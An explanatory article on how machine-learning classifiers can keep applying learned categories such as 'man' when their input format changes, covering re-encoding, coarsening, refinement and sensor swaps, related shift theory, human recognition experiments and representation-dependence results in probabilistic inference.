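# The ontology problem in machine learning: keeping object categories consistent when the input representation changes

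## What a category is to a learning system, and how its input can change

The ontology problem in machine learning is how a system can keep applying the categories of objects it has learned, such as "man", "car" or "tree", when the form of its input data changes. A machine learning system derives its rules from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. If its input comes from a camera, the system receives numbers, and its rule for "man" is a rule about those numbers. The numbers for the same person can change because the camera wears out, engineers change the file format, or a robot's camera is replaced with a radar. In philosophy, ontology is the study of what exists. Here it means the set of variables and categories that make up a system's model of the world.

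### A classifier for "man"

A classifier is a program that sorts its inputs into categories. For example, a classifier might take a small grey photograph and output "yes" if it shows a man and "no" otherwise. The photograph is a grid of 32 by 32 pixels, each holding a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white), so the program receives a list of 1,024 numbers. There are 256¹⁰²⁴ possible lists, a number with 2,467 digits.

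Torralba, Fergus and Freeman gathered 79 million pictures from the web for *80 million tiny images* and stored each in colour at 32 by 32 pixels. Each picture takes 3,072 numbers, so about 10⁷⁴⁰⁰ different pictures are possible. They estimate that a person sees roughly 10¹¹ frames in a hundred years. Pictures of real scenes make up only a tiny fraction of the possible pictures, and most of the others are noise.

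The simplest classifier has one weight for each pixel. It multiplies each pixel value by its weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the total passes a threshold. Training adjusts the weights so that the outputs match, as closely as possible, the labels people have given to a set of example photographs. A modern neural network does a far more elaborate calculation, but it is still a function f from lists of 1,024 numbers to yes or no. The function gives an answer for every such list, including lists that are just noise.

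Now suppose someone photographs the same man, at the same moment, with a camera that produces colour images of 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel needs three numbers, which makes 150,528 in all, and f is undefined for a list of that length. The simple classifier, for example, has no weight for the 1,025th number.

An engineer would probably shrink the new photograph to 32 by 32, drop the colour and then apply f. If r stands for this conversion, the system now computes f(r(x)), a new function on large photographs that depends on the engineer's choice of r. Cropping the middle of the picture instead would give a different answer for a man standing near the edge. Some networks slide one small filter across a picture of any size, so they return an answer for the large photograph without shrinking it, but that answer isn't guaranteed to be right.

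### The terms

The *input space* is the set of all data items that a system can receive in a given format. The small grey pictures form one input space and the large colour pictures form another, and no picture belongs to both.

The *sample space* is the set of possible outcomes over which one defines probabilities. For a classifier it is usually the input space paired with the labels, so one outcome is a picture together with "man" or "not man". The label is included because a picture does not always determine it. In grey pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, a man and a shop-window mannequin can produce the same 1,024 numbers, so the same picture can occur with both labels. An *event* is a set of outcomes. "The picture shows a man" is an event, and so is "the top left pixel is black". "The man has red hair" is not an event in this space, because no set of grey pictures with these labels corresponds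 to it. *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference* gives a smaller example, in which a description that uses only the attribute "colourful" has two states, true and false, while one that uses red, blue and green has more.

A *category* is a rule that sorts things into members and non-members. Logicians distinguish a concept's extent, the things it applies to, from its intent, the properties that define it. In *What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts*, Otsuka (2024) gives the example of "human", whose extent includes Socrates and Caesar and whose intent would include being bipedal and rational. The classifier f fits this scheme badly because it picks out pictures, whereas the extent of "human" consists of people.

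*On Binding Objects to Symbols* (Achille and Soatto, 2022) calls the set of pictures that f should pick out the *efflux* of a concept. The efflux is the part of a fixed set of possible data in which the concept can appear. A *discriminator* for the concept is a program that stops on every item in the fixed set and outputs 1 for exactly the items in the efflux. This definition depends on the fixed set, so a discriminator for "man" in small grey pictures is not a candidate discriminator for "man" in large colour ones.

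They also call two concepts indistinguishable if their effluxes coincide. Suppose that every small grey picture a mannequin can produce is one that some man could also have produced. Then "man" and "man or mannequin" have the same efflux, and no number of small grey pictures will separate them. In large colour pictures the effluxes may well differ, so whether a system could ever tell the two concepts apart depends on the camera. A finite set of labelled pictures leaves even more ambiguity. Achille and Soatto remark that a set of photographs labelled "kitchen" might equally stand for "indoors", "furniture" or "white stuff".

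A *latent variable* is an unobserved quantity that a model uses to explain how the data came about, such as the man's distance from the camera or the direction of the light. An *embedding* is a trained network's internal representation of an input, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers from which the network's last step computes the answer. Embeddings are specific to a network, and another network may compute quite different numbers from the same picture.

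### Scene, measurement and file

The word "picture" can mean a scene, a measurement of that scene, or a file. Suppose the scene is a man on a pavement with the sun to his left. The measurement is how much light reached each cell of the camera's sensor during the exposure, and it doesn't include the man's weight or the back of his head. The file stores the measurement as numbers in some order and some code. Saving the file in another lossless format changes only the file, while swapping the camera changes the measurement too, but not the scene.

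The learner gets only the file, so it may be unable to tell which of these has changed. The difficulty becomes apparent in *online* learning, in which a system keeps learning as data arrive. *On the Intrinsic Limits to Representationally-Adaptive Machine-Learning* (2015) observes that ordinary learning from a fixed stock of data relies on an unstated assumption of continuity in the things behind the data, and that this assumption becomes complicated when the representation also changes over time. The paper's example is a robot that maps its surroundings while working out its own position in them. A systematic rearrangement on the robot's side would be indistinguishable, even in principle, from a matching rearrangement of the world, and the mapping problem has no general solution without prior assumptions. Likewise, if dark and light are suddenly swapped in every picture, a system that has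 only the pictures cannot strictly rule out that the shades in the world have changed.

### Four kinds of change

For a given scene, we may or may not be able to compute the new data item from the old one, and likewise the old from the new, which gives four cases.

| Kind of change | New from old? | Old from new? | Example for "man" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-encoding | yes | yes | The file stores the photograph as a negative, so that each value v becomes 255 − v |
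| Coarsening | yes | no | Software shrinks the large colour photograph to 32 by 32 grey pixels |
| Refinement | no | yes | The large colour camera replaces the small grey one |
| Sensor change | no | no | A radar replaces the camera |

A re-encoding can ruin a classifier even though it loses no information. In the simple classifier with one weight per pixel, the total for a negative equals 255 times the sum of the weights, minus the total for the original. The photographs that scored highest as men therefore score lowest as negatives. The function still returns a score for each negative, so the program runs without an error message.

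In the coarsening, each grey pixel replaces a block of 7 by 7 colour pixels, so 147 numbers become one. Photographs of a man with and without a thin moustache may end up as the same list. How much this loss of detail matters depends on the task. Torralba and his co-authors asked six people to sort 585 colour pictures into 15 kinds of scene, such as kitchen, street and forest, and found that the recognition rate at 32 by 32 pixels was only 7% below the rate at full size. Six other people, who saw the pictures in grey, needed about 64 by 64 pixels. The small grey pictures in the running example therefore contain less detail than people need to recognise scenes. For faces, Torralba and his co-authors cite studies in which 16 by 16 pixels were enough, so a man in a portrait is probably still recognisable after the coarsening, but a man on the far side of a street may not be.

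Refinement is the same relation between two formats in the opposite direction, with the new format more detailed than the old. It is a separate case for a learner because the labels belong to the old format. On average, one small grey picture corresponds to 256¹⁴⁹⁵⁰⁴ large colour ones, some of which show men and others mannequins. The old rule still works on large pictures converted to the old format, but it cannot distinguish pictures that the conversion makes identical. The people who labelled the small pictures may never have had to decide how to label mannequins.

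A radar sends out radio waves and records the echoes, which give the man's distance and speed but not the colour of his jacket. The photograph shows the colour but gives only a rough idea of the distance. The only connection between the two records is that they are of the same man.

Actual changes rarely fit just one type. A new phone may have a sharper camera, which refines the input, and software that smooths skin and compresses the file, which coarsens it. Even the "yes" entries for refinement are idealised, because shrinking a new image can't exactly reproduce the old camera's blur and grain.

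### Neighbouring problems

The most closely related problem is *distribution shift*, in which a system is given data with different frequencies from those it trained on. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, define it in the standard way, using two probability distributions over one shared space of inputs and labels. In the best-studied form, covariate shift, the frequencies of the inputs change while the probability of each label given the input stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a system that trains on photographs of cats and dogs and then has to classify cartoons of them. For "man", the equivalent would be training on small grey photographs and then classifying small grey drawings.

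In *concept shift*, unlike covariate shift, the rule that assigns labels to inputs changes. The standard theory of concept shift has a problem even when the old and new data share an input space. The usual measure compares the old and new labelling rules at the same input and averages the difference. Chen and Xia show that if the new data include pictures that never occurred in the old data, the old rule has no definite value on them, so the average can take any value. They instead pair old pictures with nearby new ones and compare the labels in each pair. This requires a distance between old and new pictures, but there is no distance between a list of 1,024 numbers and a list of 150,528 unless someone supplies a way to compare them.

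Chen and Xia allow the shared space to be the output of an earlier learner, so two networks could map both formats into embeddings in one common space, and the change of format would then be a distribution shift. But whoever builds that space must first decide which large pictures lie close to which small ones, which is most of the original problem. The distinction between a change of format and a distribution shift is also blurred for re-encodings like the negative, where the old and new lists belong to the same input space. Formally, that is a distribution shift, but an exact, reversible rule connects each new picture to an old one.

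Changing the input format can even change the type of distribution shift. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) defines covariate shift relative to a stated set of features and examines whether it persists when those features carry less information, which it does not always do. For example, large colour pictures might always distinguish men from mannequins, both in the street and in a department store, so that moving the camera from one to the other changes only how often different pictures occur. If the pictures are then shrunk until men and mannequins become the same upright blur, 99 in 100 blurs might be men in the street, but only 50 in 100 in the store. The same input now has a different probability of being a man in each place, so the covariate shift has become a concept shift, even though the definition of a man has not changed.

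The owners of a dataset may decide that "man" should no longer cover boys of sixteen, which changes the labels but leaves every picture as it was. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) treats such movements of class boundaries as the hardest kind of shift, because the change happens outside the learning procedure and no method can withstand arbitrary changes of this sort. The learner needs new labels. When the camera changes instead, the word still covers the same people and they can still be photographed, so the learner has at least something constant to use.

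Knowledge engineers, who write down expert knowledge in a form that computers can process, use "ontology" in another sense, to mean an explicit catalogue of concepts and their relations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontology and Information Systems* quotes Gruber's phrase for this, "a specification of a conceptualization", and gives two main reasons for building one. It keeps the use of a term in a program from changing as different programmers work on it, and it lets separate systems exchange data. Otsuka mentions SNOMED CT, which organises medical terms in this way. Such a catalogue can state that every man is an adult human being, but it does not determine which arrays of pixels show a man, so two classifiers could both be consistent with the catalogue while disagreeing about every photograph.

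"Ontology problem" is not a settled name for the difficulty with changing inputs. Writers on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, use "ontology identification" for a related question about goals. The tutorial *ontology identification* defines it as the question of how to give an agent a goal when its representation of the world is likely to change in unforeseen ways. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, also uses the name "ontological crisis" and counts changes in a model's level of detail as one form of it.

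Two questions remain about the classifier and its new camera. What would make a rule for the large colour pictures define the same category as the old rule for the small grey ones? And when does a learner that has the old category acquire that new rule?

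## When a category can be carried to a new kind of input

The classifier for "man" can keep working after the input changes if the new data can be converted back into the old representation. Such a conversion, p, exists when the change is a re-encoding or a refinement. The new classifier is then f(p(x)), which converts the new picture x and applies the old classifier f to the result.

After a re-encoding, f(p(x)) reproduces the old category exactly, provided someone knows p, the map from new inputs back to old ones. Take the simple classifier with one weight per pixel and a threshold t, and suppose that the files now store negatives. Then p replaces each value v with 255 − v, and f(p(x)) is another classifier of the same type, in which every weight has the opposite sign and the threshold is t − 255S, where S is the sum of the old weights. It gives each negative the answer that f gave the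 original.

After a refinement, p shrinks the large colour photograph to a small grey one. Again, f(p(x)) gives an answer for every new picture, but it doesn't use the new detail.

### Coarsening

In a coarsening, the conversion c instead turns old pictures into new ones, often many into the same one. The system needs a rule g for the new pictures such that g(c(x)) = f(x) for every old picture x. Such a rule exists only if all the pictures that c merges have the same label. If a man and a mannequin shrink to the same 1,024 numbers, g receives the same input for both and must mislabel one of them. In practice, this condition matters only for pictures that actually occur, which excludes almost all the noise.

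When pictures with different labels shrink to the same coarse picture, the coarse picture can at best be given a probability of belonging to the category. The probability that it shows a man is the combined frequency of the pictures of men that shrink to it, divided by the combined frequency of all the pictures that shrink to it. The coarse rule depends on these frequencies, whereas f did not, so its result changes with the camera's location, as it did for the upright blurs in the street and the department store.

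### Sixteen small images

There are 16 possible black-and-white pictures of 2 by 2 pixels. Suppose that all of them are equally common and that the category is "vertical bar", meaning a black column next to a white one, which two of the pictures show. If each picture is replaced with its average, a single grey value, the 16 pictures are reduced to five greys, because the average depends only on the number of black pixels.

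| Black pixels | Pictures | Vertical bars among them | At least half black? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | no |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | yes |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | yes |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | yes |

The middle grey can come from six pictures: two vertical bars, two horizontal bars and two diagonals. The chance of a vertical bar is therefore 1/3. Answering "no" is wrong for two of the six pictures and answering "yes" is wrong for four, so the most accurate rule always answers "no". It errs on only 2 of the 16 pictures, or 12.5%, but it misses every vertical bar. For some purposes the probability is more useful than the most likely answer. For example, a car should probably brake if there is a 1/3 chance that a pedestrian is ahead.

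The category "at least half black" can be carried over without error because each grey is either entirely inside it or entirely outside it. The 16 pictures can be sorted into members and non-members in 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways, but only 2⁵ = 32 of these include or exclude each of the five greys as a whole. So only one category in 2,048 can be carried over this way.

The result depends on how common each picture is and how the software averages the pixels. If each vertical bar were ten times as common as each other picture, a middle grey would come from a vertical bar with probability 20/24, and the best rule would be to answer "yes" to it. If the software averaged each column separately, every picture would become two greys instead of one. Vertical bars could then still be identified without error, because no other picture has one fully black and one fully white column, but horizontal bars could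 not be distinguished from diagonals. An engineer who knows in advance which categories matter can choose a conversion that preserves them.

### The best achievable error

Averaging the pixels did not make either category easier to recognise. No processing of the input can lower the best achievable error, because any rule g for processed pictures c(x) gives a rule g(c(x)) for the original pictures that makes exactly the same mistakes. The best rule for the originals is therefore at least as good as the best rule for the processed pictures. Processing also cannot increase the information that data contain about a label, a matching result in information theory called the data processing inequality.

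The statistician David Blackwell extended the comparison from one category to every decision that someone might base on the data. He called any source of data about an unknown state an "experiment". His *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) counts experiment A as more informative than experiment B if every level of risk attainable with B is also attainable with A. According to QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, the central result is that A is at least as useful as B to every decision maker exactly when one can generate B's data from A's by adding randomness. For questions with two possible answers, Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) showed that several ways of comparing experiments agree, and that the two kinds of error are enough to describe an experiment. For "man", these errors are calling a mannequin a man and missing a man.

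By this standard, the large colour camera is at least as good as the small grey one for any purpose. A camera and a radar cannot be ranked this way across all questions, because the camera is better for identifying the colour of a jacket and the radar is better for measuring speed. They may still be ranked for a single question. If the photographs always showed whether a man was present, one could imitate the radar by picking a random echo from past records of men when the photograph showed a man, and from records of other things when it did not. The radar would then add nothing on that question, even though nobody can compute the actual echo from the photograph.

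These results concern the best possible rule, which engineers rarely have. *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* (2025) points out that a classifier has to learn from samples because the true distributions are unknown, so processing the data first can improve the learned classifier. In the 2 by 2 example, a learner with no prior assumptions must see all 16 pictures to learn "at least half black", but it needs only five examples if it receives the greys. The paper describes the benefit as obvious when the classifier is already trained and the processing makes new data more like the training data. Shrinking a large photograph for the old classifier is an example. It destroys most of the detail, but f cannot use the photograph otherwise.

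### Pairing two sensors

When a radar replaces the camera, neither kind of data can be converted into the other, and separate collections of photographs and radar records do not show which echoes come from which objects. Suppose half the photographs show a man and half the radar records contain an echo moving at walking pace. These figures are equally consistent with a street where every man produces such an echo and nothing else does, and with one where the men stand still and the echoes come from dogs.

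Paired records can distinguish the two streets. Engineers mount both sensors on one car, so that each photograph has a radar record of the same scene at the same moment. The old classifier labels each photograph, and a new classifier trains on the matching radar record with the same label. People could label the radar records directly, but most would find the photographs far easier to read. The sensors must be synchronized, because if the radar lags by a second, the label "man" may end up on the echo of a passing cyclist. When the old classifier mislabels a photograph, the new one trains on that wrong label too.

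Even perfect pairing cannot supply a distinction that the new sensor does not register. If a man and a lamp post return identical echoes, the paired data will show how often such an echo comes from a man, but a classifier using the echo alone can only give a probability that the object is a man. Harnad (2003) likewise argues in *Cognition is categorization* that a creature without sonar sensors cannot do what a bat does unless it has instruments to help.

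### How much people recognise in small pictures

Nobody can list all the real photographs that a conversion merges, but experiments with people can partly measure how well a category survives. If people can still sort the shrunken pictures, the category has survived at least that well, because the best possible rule makes no more mistakes than they do. A better rule might still succeed where people fail.

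Torralba and colleagues found that people could still recognise most scenes at 32 by 32 colour pixels. In another test, four people each viewed 200 to 400 colour pictures, shrunk until the shorter side was 32 pixels, and judged whether each one contained a car. They missed about 10% of the cars but still did better than the best computer vision programs of the time, which were given the same pictures at full resolution.

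Other participants outlined and named the objects in 32 by 32 pictures, and they named more than 80% of the outlined objects correctly. Some of these objects covered only a few pixels, and people could not identify them when the researchers cut them out and showed them alone. People had evidently used the rest of the picture to identify them. A few grey pixels may fit a lamp and a vase equally well, but a lamp is more likely if they are next to a bed. Whether a classifier can still apply a category at a lower resolution therefore depends on how much of the scene it receives as well as on the number of pixels per object.

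In *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016) repeatedly cropped a photograph of an object or lowered its resolution until more than half of the participants failed to identify it. A *minimal recognisable configuration* is a patch that people can still recognise, although they fail on all five slightly reduced versions of it. According to Ullman's lecture slides, *Minimal Images Class*, the search took over 15,000 participants.

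Recognition fails abruptly when a minimal patch is reduced. In one pair from Ullman's slides, 93% of people recognised the minimal patch and 3% recognised its reduced version. In others the rate fell from 79% to zero and from 88% to 14%. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* gives an average drop of 71 percentage points for people, against 14 points for computer vision programs on the same patches. Ullman's slides report an average of 16.9 minimal patches per class of object, so an ordinary photograph contains many separate clues, each sufficient by itself. This probably explains why a whole picture can be shrunk much further than a single patch before people stop recognising it. It also means that there is no single resolution below which people stop recognising "man".

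People may fail to recognise a patch even when it contains enough information to identify the object. Casile et al. showed 12 epilepsy patients grey pictures for one second each. After seeing the full pictures, the participants quickly learned to recognise the same reduced patches they had failed on before. Some of this improvement may be memory of particular photographs, which would not help with a new photograph of a similar object. But at least some of the earlier failures came from the viewers' limited knowledge rather than a lack of pixels.

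### What a sharper camera reveals

Refining the input reveals distinctions that the old labels don't capture. An upright blur that the old system labelled "man" may turn out, in the large colour picture, to be a man, a mannequin or a statue, but f(p(x)) labels all three "man". Refinement has this problem even though the old rule still runs and no information is lost, which makes it look easier than coarsening.

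In the 2 by 2 example, labels for single greys don't determine which pictures are bars. Suppose a system has only ever received single greys, and people who also saw only the greys have taught it to call the middle one "bar". It then gets a camera that provides all four pixels. Six pictures have the middle grey as their average, and there are 64 ways to divide them into bars and other things. Under the old rule, all six are bars, including the diagonals, but the labellers never considered how to divide them. If the labellers had instead seen the original pictures and applied "bar" to exactly two of the six, the system would have learned that a third of the middle greys were bars, but it would still have 15 possible pairs to choose from.

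Harnad's *Uncomplemented Categories, or, What is it Like to be a Bachelor?* explains why labels leave such gaps. People learn a category by distinguishing its members from things they might confuse with them, so the features they settle on only have to rule out those alternatives. His example is a group of Soviet immigrants who pick wild mushrooms around Princeton. The features that separated edible from poisonous mushrooms at home may fail in America, where different poisonous species grow. The pickers' rule was never wrong at home, and they may have had no way to discover its limits there.

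Harnad also describes a program that has to sort clean outlines of trees and animals. It draws a line across a critical part of each outline and counts the crossings, answering "animal" if there are two or more and "tree" otherwise. This rule fails on a tree with a forked trunk or a stork standing on one leg. The classifier for "man" may likewise have learned to detect upright shapes of roughly a certain width, which was enough to distinguish men from cars and trees.

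The mushroom pickers encountered new alternatives because they moved. With a new camera, the alternatives may have been there all along, such as mannequins in a shop window that the system can only now tell from men. More pictures alone will not settle how to categorize the mannequins. A program that groups similar pictures might find that the old blurs form three clusters, but it could not tell from the clusters which ones people call "man". Harnad notes in the 2003 paper that the same things can usually be grouped correctly in many ways. Someone may want to sort newborn chicks by sex one time and by species another, so the learner needs feedback about which grouping is wanted. For the new camera, the easiest feedback to get is probably a set of new labels for pictures that looked identical or nearly identical with the old camera.

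A still sharper camera may reopen the question, for example when a wax figure is good enough to pass for a man. Achille and Soatto argue that a system that receives its data passively has to keep adding such examples to its training set, and always lags behind the people making the imitations. A system that controls its own sensor, such as by moving around the figure, can in theory identify a physical object after finitely many observations. But an outside observer could not know when it had succeeded, so Achille and Soatto conclude that checking has to continue.

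### Three tests of sameness

To decide whether a rule g for the new pictures defines the same category as f, one needs a test, and there are at least three candidates:

- **The map test:** g gives the same answers as the old rule after conversion, so g(x) = f(p(x)) for every new picture x.
- **The world test:** g picks out pictures of the same things in the world, which here are men.
- **The labeller test:** g agrees with the labels that people give when they look at the new pictures.

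The tests often agree, but they can disagree about a mannequin. If its small grey picture looks like a man, g must output "man" to pass the map test and "not man" to pass the other two. The tests can disagree in a different way about a street performer who is painted silver and stands motionless. He is a man, and his blurred picture looks like one, but people who see the sharp photograph may label him a statue.

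Each test suits a different use. A photo archive whose searches should return the same results after an upgrade needs the map test, which a computer can run without new labels. But a rule that passes this test repeats every mistake of the old rule and gains nothing from the new camera. A self-driving car needs the world test, because it must not hit the performer. That test requires some access to the world besides the pictures, such as a person who walks up to the figure and checks, or a definition of the category by what causes the pictures. In practice, most developers use the labeller test because labels are what they have.

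Some pictures produce a disagreement among all three. *Hybrid images* (Oliva, Torralba and Schyns, 2006) combines an angry man's face and a stern woman's face in one picture, which looks like the woman from close up and like the man from a few metres away.

The method treats a picture as a sum of waves of brightness. Slow waves make up the broad patches of light and dark, and fast waves make up the edges and fine lines. The hybrid is H = I₁·G₁ + I₂·(1 − G₂), where I₁ is the man's picture and I₂ is the woman's. Each multiplication changes the strength of the waves. The filter G₁ keeps the man's slow waves, and 1 − G₂ keeps the woman's fast ones. In one hybrid, these filters reach half strength at 16 and 48 cycles across the picture, respectively. A grid 32 pixels wide can hold at most 16 cycles across, so with filters like these, shrinking the hybrid to 32 by 32 would remove nearly all of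 the woman and leave the man.

To pass the map test, then, g should output "man". The labeller test gives "woman" if the labellers are close to the screen and "man" if they are far from it. The world test gives no answer, because the picture combines two people instead of showing one.

Even at a fixed distance, the part of such a picture that people use can vary. Oliva and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Schyns and Oliva in which hybrid faces appeared for only 50 milliseconds. Participants asked to name the emotion used the coarse face, while those asked to give the sex used the coarse and fine faces equally often. None reported noticing two faces. A hurried labeller may therefore base the label "man" on the coarse face on one occasion and the fine face on another.

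What a person saw a moment earlier also affects how they see an image. *Spatial frequency integration during active perception* (Brady and Oliva, 2012) used hybrids that combined a neutral and an emotional expression of the same person. Eight people judged 18 of these faces in two sets of trials. In one set, they stood at fixed distances between 0.5 and 6 metres, and their choices gave the distance at which both expressions were equally apparent. In the other, they walked towards or away from each face and stopped when it looked equally like both expressions. When approaching, they stopped within about 11 cm of the fixed-distance result, a difference that was not statistically significant. When walking away, they stopped about 107 cm beyond it, where they chose the expression shown in fine detail only 23% of the time in the fixed-distance trials.

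Slow reactions do not explain the result well, since they should have delayed the switch in both directions. The figures were nearly the same in an experiment where 18 other people sat still while the faces grew or shrank on a screen. With hybrids of scenes instead of faces, the effect of walking away was about half as large. The labeller test would give a definite answer only if a dataset's owners fixed the size of each picture and the viewing distance, and prevented labellers from seeing a sharper version first.

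Brady and Oliva interpret the asymmetry as good inference. People update their view as detail arrives and keep their earlier interpretation as detail disappears. A system that tracks a man as he moves away could likewise keep the label from the sharp picture when the figure becomes a blur. This works only if the system can tell that the blur is the same man.

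## Why the same examples can teach different categories

Suppose engineers store the same labelled scenes in two formats and train the same kind of classifier on each. The two classifiers may learn different categories, even if every label is right and both formats keep all the information. The argument for this has three premises:

1. A realistic set of examples fits a great many rules.
2. A learner therefore has to prefer some of those rules to others.
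3. Which rules it prefers depends on the notation of the inputs.

If these conditions hold, changing the representation can change the learned rule even when the scenes and labels stay the same. "Prefer" here means that the training procedure returns one rule that fits the examples instead of another that also fits.

### How many rules fit

The essay *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* counts the possible categories in a small textbook example, in which a program has to learn which days are good for tennis. Each day has a sky (sunny, cloudy or rainy), a temperature (warm or cold), a humidity (normal or high) and a wind (strong or weak), so there are 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 possible days. Any set of these days could be the category, so there are 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 possible categories.

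Each labelled day rules out half of the categories that still fit. Three labelled days therefore leave 2,097,152 categories, and any given unlabelled day is in exactly half of them. The examples alone give no reason to expect that day to be good rather than bad.

The first premise fails if the examples cover the whole input space, as 24 labelled days would, but only tiny spaces can be covered this way. Forty yes-or-no attributes allow more than a trillion possible items, and there are far more possible greyscale photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. Most of the rules that fit a set of photographs are arbitrary lists of unrelated pictures. An engineer would ignore these rules, which already means preferring some rules to others.

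### Why a learner needs a preference

The tennis program in the essay considers only rules that fix some attributes and leave the rest open, such as "warm, with high humidity". There are 108 of these, plus one rule that rejects every day. The program's three examples are two good days, both sunny, warm and humid but with different winds, and one bad day that was rainy, cold, humid and windy. Only six of the 109 rules fit them. If each further day rules out half of the remaining rules, about three more days will leave just one. But the program cannot express "sunny or warm", so it can never learn that rule, even if it is the right one.

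The simple classifier for "man" has a similar restriction, because it can only compare a weighted sum of pixels with a threshold. Neural networks can represent far more rules, but *Solomonoff induction* (2026) argues that every learning method, including deep networks, must make restrictive assumptions. A network's assumptions come from its architecture and training procedure, so they are harder to identify than the tennis program's list of 109 rules.

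A learner with no preference among the rules that fit its examples could give no answer for any picture outside them, or it could take a majority vote over all those rules, which would tie on every new picture.

A learner that instead groups each new picture with the old ones it most resembles also needs a preference, as the *ugly duckling theorem*, which Satosi Watanabe derived in 1969, shows. Suppose we measure how similar two things are by counting the classes that contain both. Two men, a mannequin and a lamp post can form 2⁴ = 16 possible classes. Four of these contain both men: the two men alone, the men and the mannequin, the men and the lamp post, and all four objects. Every other pair also shares exactly four classes, so by this count a man is as similar to a lamp post as he is to another man.

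We get the usual answer only if some classes count for more than others. If the class of the two men counts ten times as much as any other class, the men score 13 and every other pair scores 4. Comparing pictures pixel by pixel also involves a weighting, which gives every pixel's brightness the same weight and ignores everything else that could be calculated from the pixels. Similarity is still useful despite the theorem. Evolution probably supplied much of the weighting that people rely on, which works well enough for tasks such as avoiding tigers, but a machine has to get its weighting from somewhere too.

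### One game in two notations

Two players take turns choosing numbers from 1 to 9, without repeats. The first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. This is noughts and crosses in another notation. In a square with the rows 2-7-6, 9-5-1 and 4-3-8, every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, and no other three numbers do. Choosing a number is therefore the same as marking a cell, and someone who thinks in sums can play against someone who thinks in lines if they have a list matching numbers to cells.

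The two players differ when the rules change. If the target becomes 16, the number player only has to replace 15 with 16. There are still eight winning sets, such as 1, 6 and 9, but none forms a line in the square, so the grid player has to memorise eight scattered patterns. If diagonals stop counting, the grid player only has to drop two lines. The number player has to remember that 15 still wins unless the three numbers are 5 and two even ones, which looks like an odd exception.

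The same difference can also affect what the players learn. Suppose that neither knows the rules, and both watch six games whose winning sets are the three rows and the three columns. Each set adds up to 15, so a learner that tries simple sums will expect 2, 5 and 8 to win as well, while a learner that tries rows and columns before diagonals will expect them not to. The learners have acquired different categories that both fit the six examples, even though they saw the same games and the translation between the notations is exact.

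Some changes of notation don't have this effect. For example, a program might give each new picture the label of the closest old one, measuring distance as the sum of the absolute differences between pixel values. Storing every picture as a negative leaves these differences, and therefore the program's answers, unchanged. Shuffling the pixels of every picture into the same new order doesn't change the answers either.

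But suppose the new format multiplies each value by 3 and keeps the remainder after division by 256. This is also reversible, but it changes the distances. Suppose the examples are two single-pixel pictures, with 0 labelled "dark" and 255 labelled "light". In the original format, a new pixel of 171 is closer to 255, so the program answers "light". In the new format, 0 stays 0, 255 becomes 253 and 171 becomes 1, so the program answers "dark".

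The third premise is therefore true for some pairs of learner and re-encoding but not others. Suppose φ converts old pictures into new ones. The learner acquires the same category in both formats if it gives each rule g for the new pictures the same rank as the matching rule g(φ(x)) for the old ones. Trained networks have no explicit ranking, so researchers have to test experimentally how closely they meet this condition.

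### A learner that ignores all changes of format

A learner that passes this test for every re-encoding can exist, but it learns nothing about new pictures. For any two pictures a and b that are not among its examples, there is a format that swaps them and leaves every other picture alone. The examples look the same in the old and new formats, so the learner returns the same rule f. The new format writes the old picture a as b, so keeping the category the same requires f(b) = f(a). This holds for any two unseen pictures, so the learner must call all of them "man" or none of them.

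Joseph Halpern and Daphne Koller prove related results about reasoning with probabilities in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*. The procedures they study take a list of statements, such as "half of all birds fly", and return probabilities for other events. The best-known procedure, *maximum entropy*, picks the probability distribution that spreads probability most evenly while still fitting the statements. This is the distribution with the highest entropy, −Σ μ(x) log₂ μ(x), where μ(x) is the probability of state x. Without any statements, the procedure gives every state the same probability.

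Suppose we know nothing about an object and want the probability that it is colourful. If "colourful" is the only attribute, the answer is 1/2. If the attributes are instead red, blue and green, each true or false, there are eight states. "Colourful" now means that at least one of the three is true, which holds in seven states, so the answer is 7/8. If an object can have at most one of the colours, there are four states and the answer is 3/4.

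The second example starts from the statement that half of all birds fly, which either of two pairs of attributes can fully express. With "bird" and "flies", there are four states, each with probability 1/4, so the probability that something is a bird is 1/2. With "bird" and "flying bird", there are only three states, because a flying bird must be a bird. Each has probability 1/3, so the probability that something is a bird rises to 2/3.

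To define what would avoid such results, Halpern and Koller treat a change of representation as a mapping from events in one description to events in another. The mapping must preserve "or" and "not". It is *faithful* if one event implies another in the old description exactly when their counterparts do in the new one, so the translation adds no information. An old event may correspond to several new states, so the definition covers refinements as well as re-encodings. A procedure is *representation independent* if its conclusions stay the same under every faithful mapping.

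Their main theorem about representation-independent procedures concerns knowledge that contains only certainties, such as "every flying bird is a bird". From such knowledge, these procedures can conclude essentially nothing beyond what follows by logic. They give probability 1 to events that must happen and 0 to events that can't, and for any other event they can conclude at most that the probability lies between 0 and 1.

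Suppose that a procedure, given no information, assigns "colourful" a probability α strictly between 0 and 1. If nothing is known about red things, translating "colourful" as "red" is a faithful mapping, so "red" must also have probability α, and so must "blue" and "green". If an object has at most one colour, the probability that it is red, blue or green is then 3α. But "colourful" also translates as "red, blue or green", so that probability must also be α. Then 3α = α, so α must be 0, which contradicts the assumption that it is greater than 0.

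The result is weaker for knowledge that includes probabilities. In 1995 Halpern and Koller claimed that the theorem still held, given a mild further condition, but Jaeger showed a year later that it did not. Halpern and Koller's later paper includes a counterexample, a procedure that is representation independent but has no practical use. When the only information is that some event has a probability of at least 1/4, the procedure concludes that the probability is at least 1/3. In all other cases it draws only the conclusions that follow logically.

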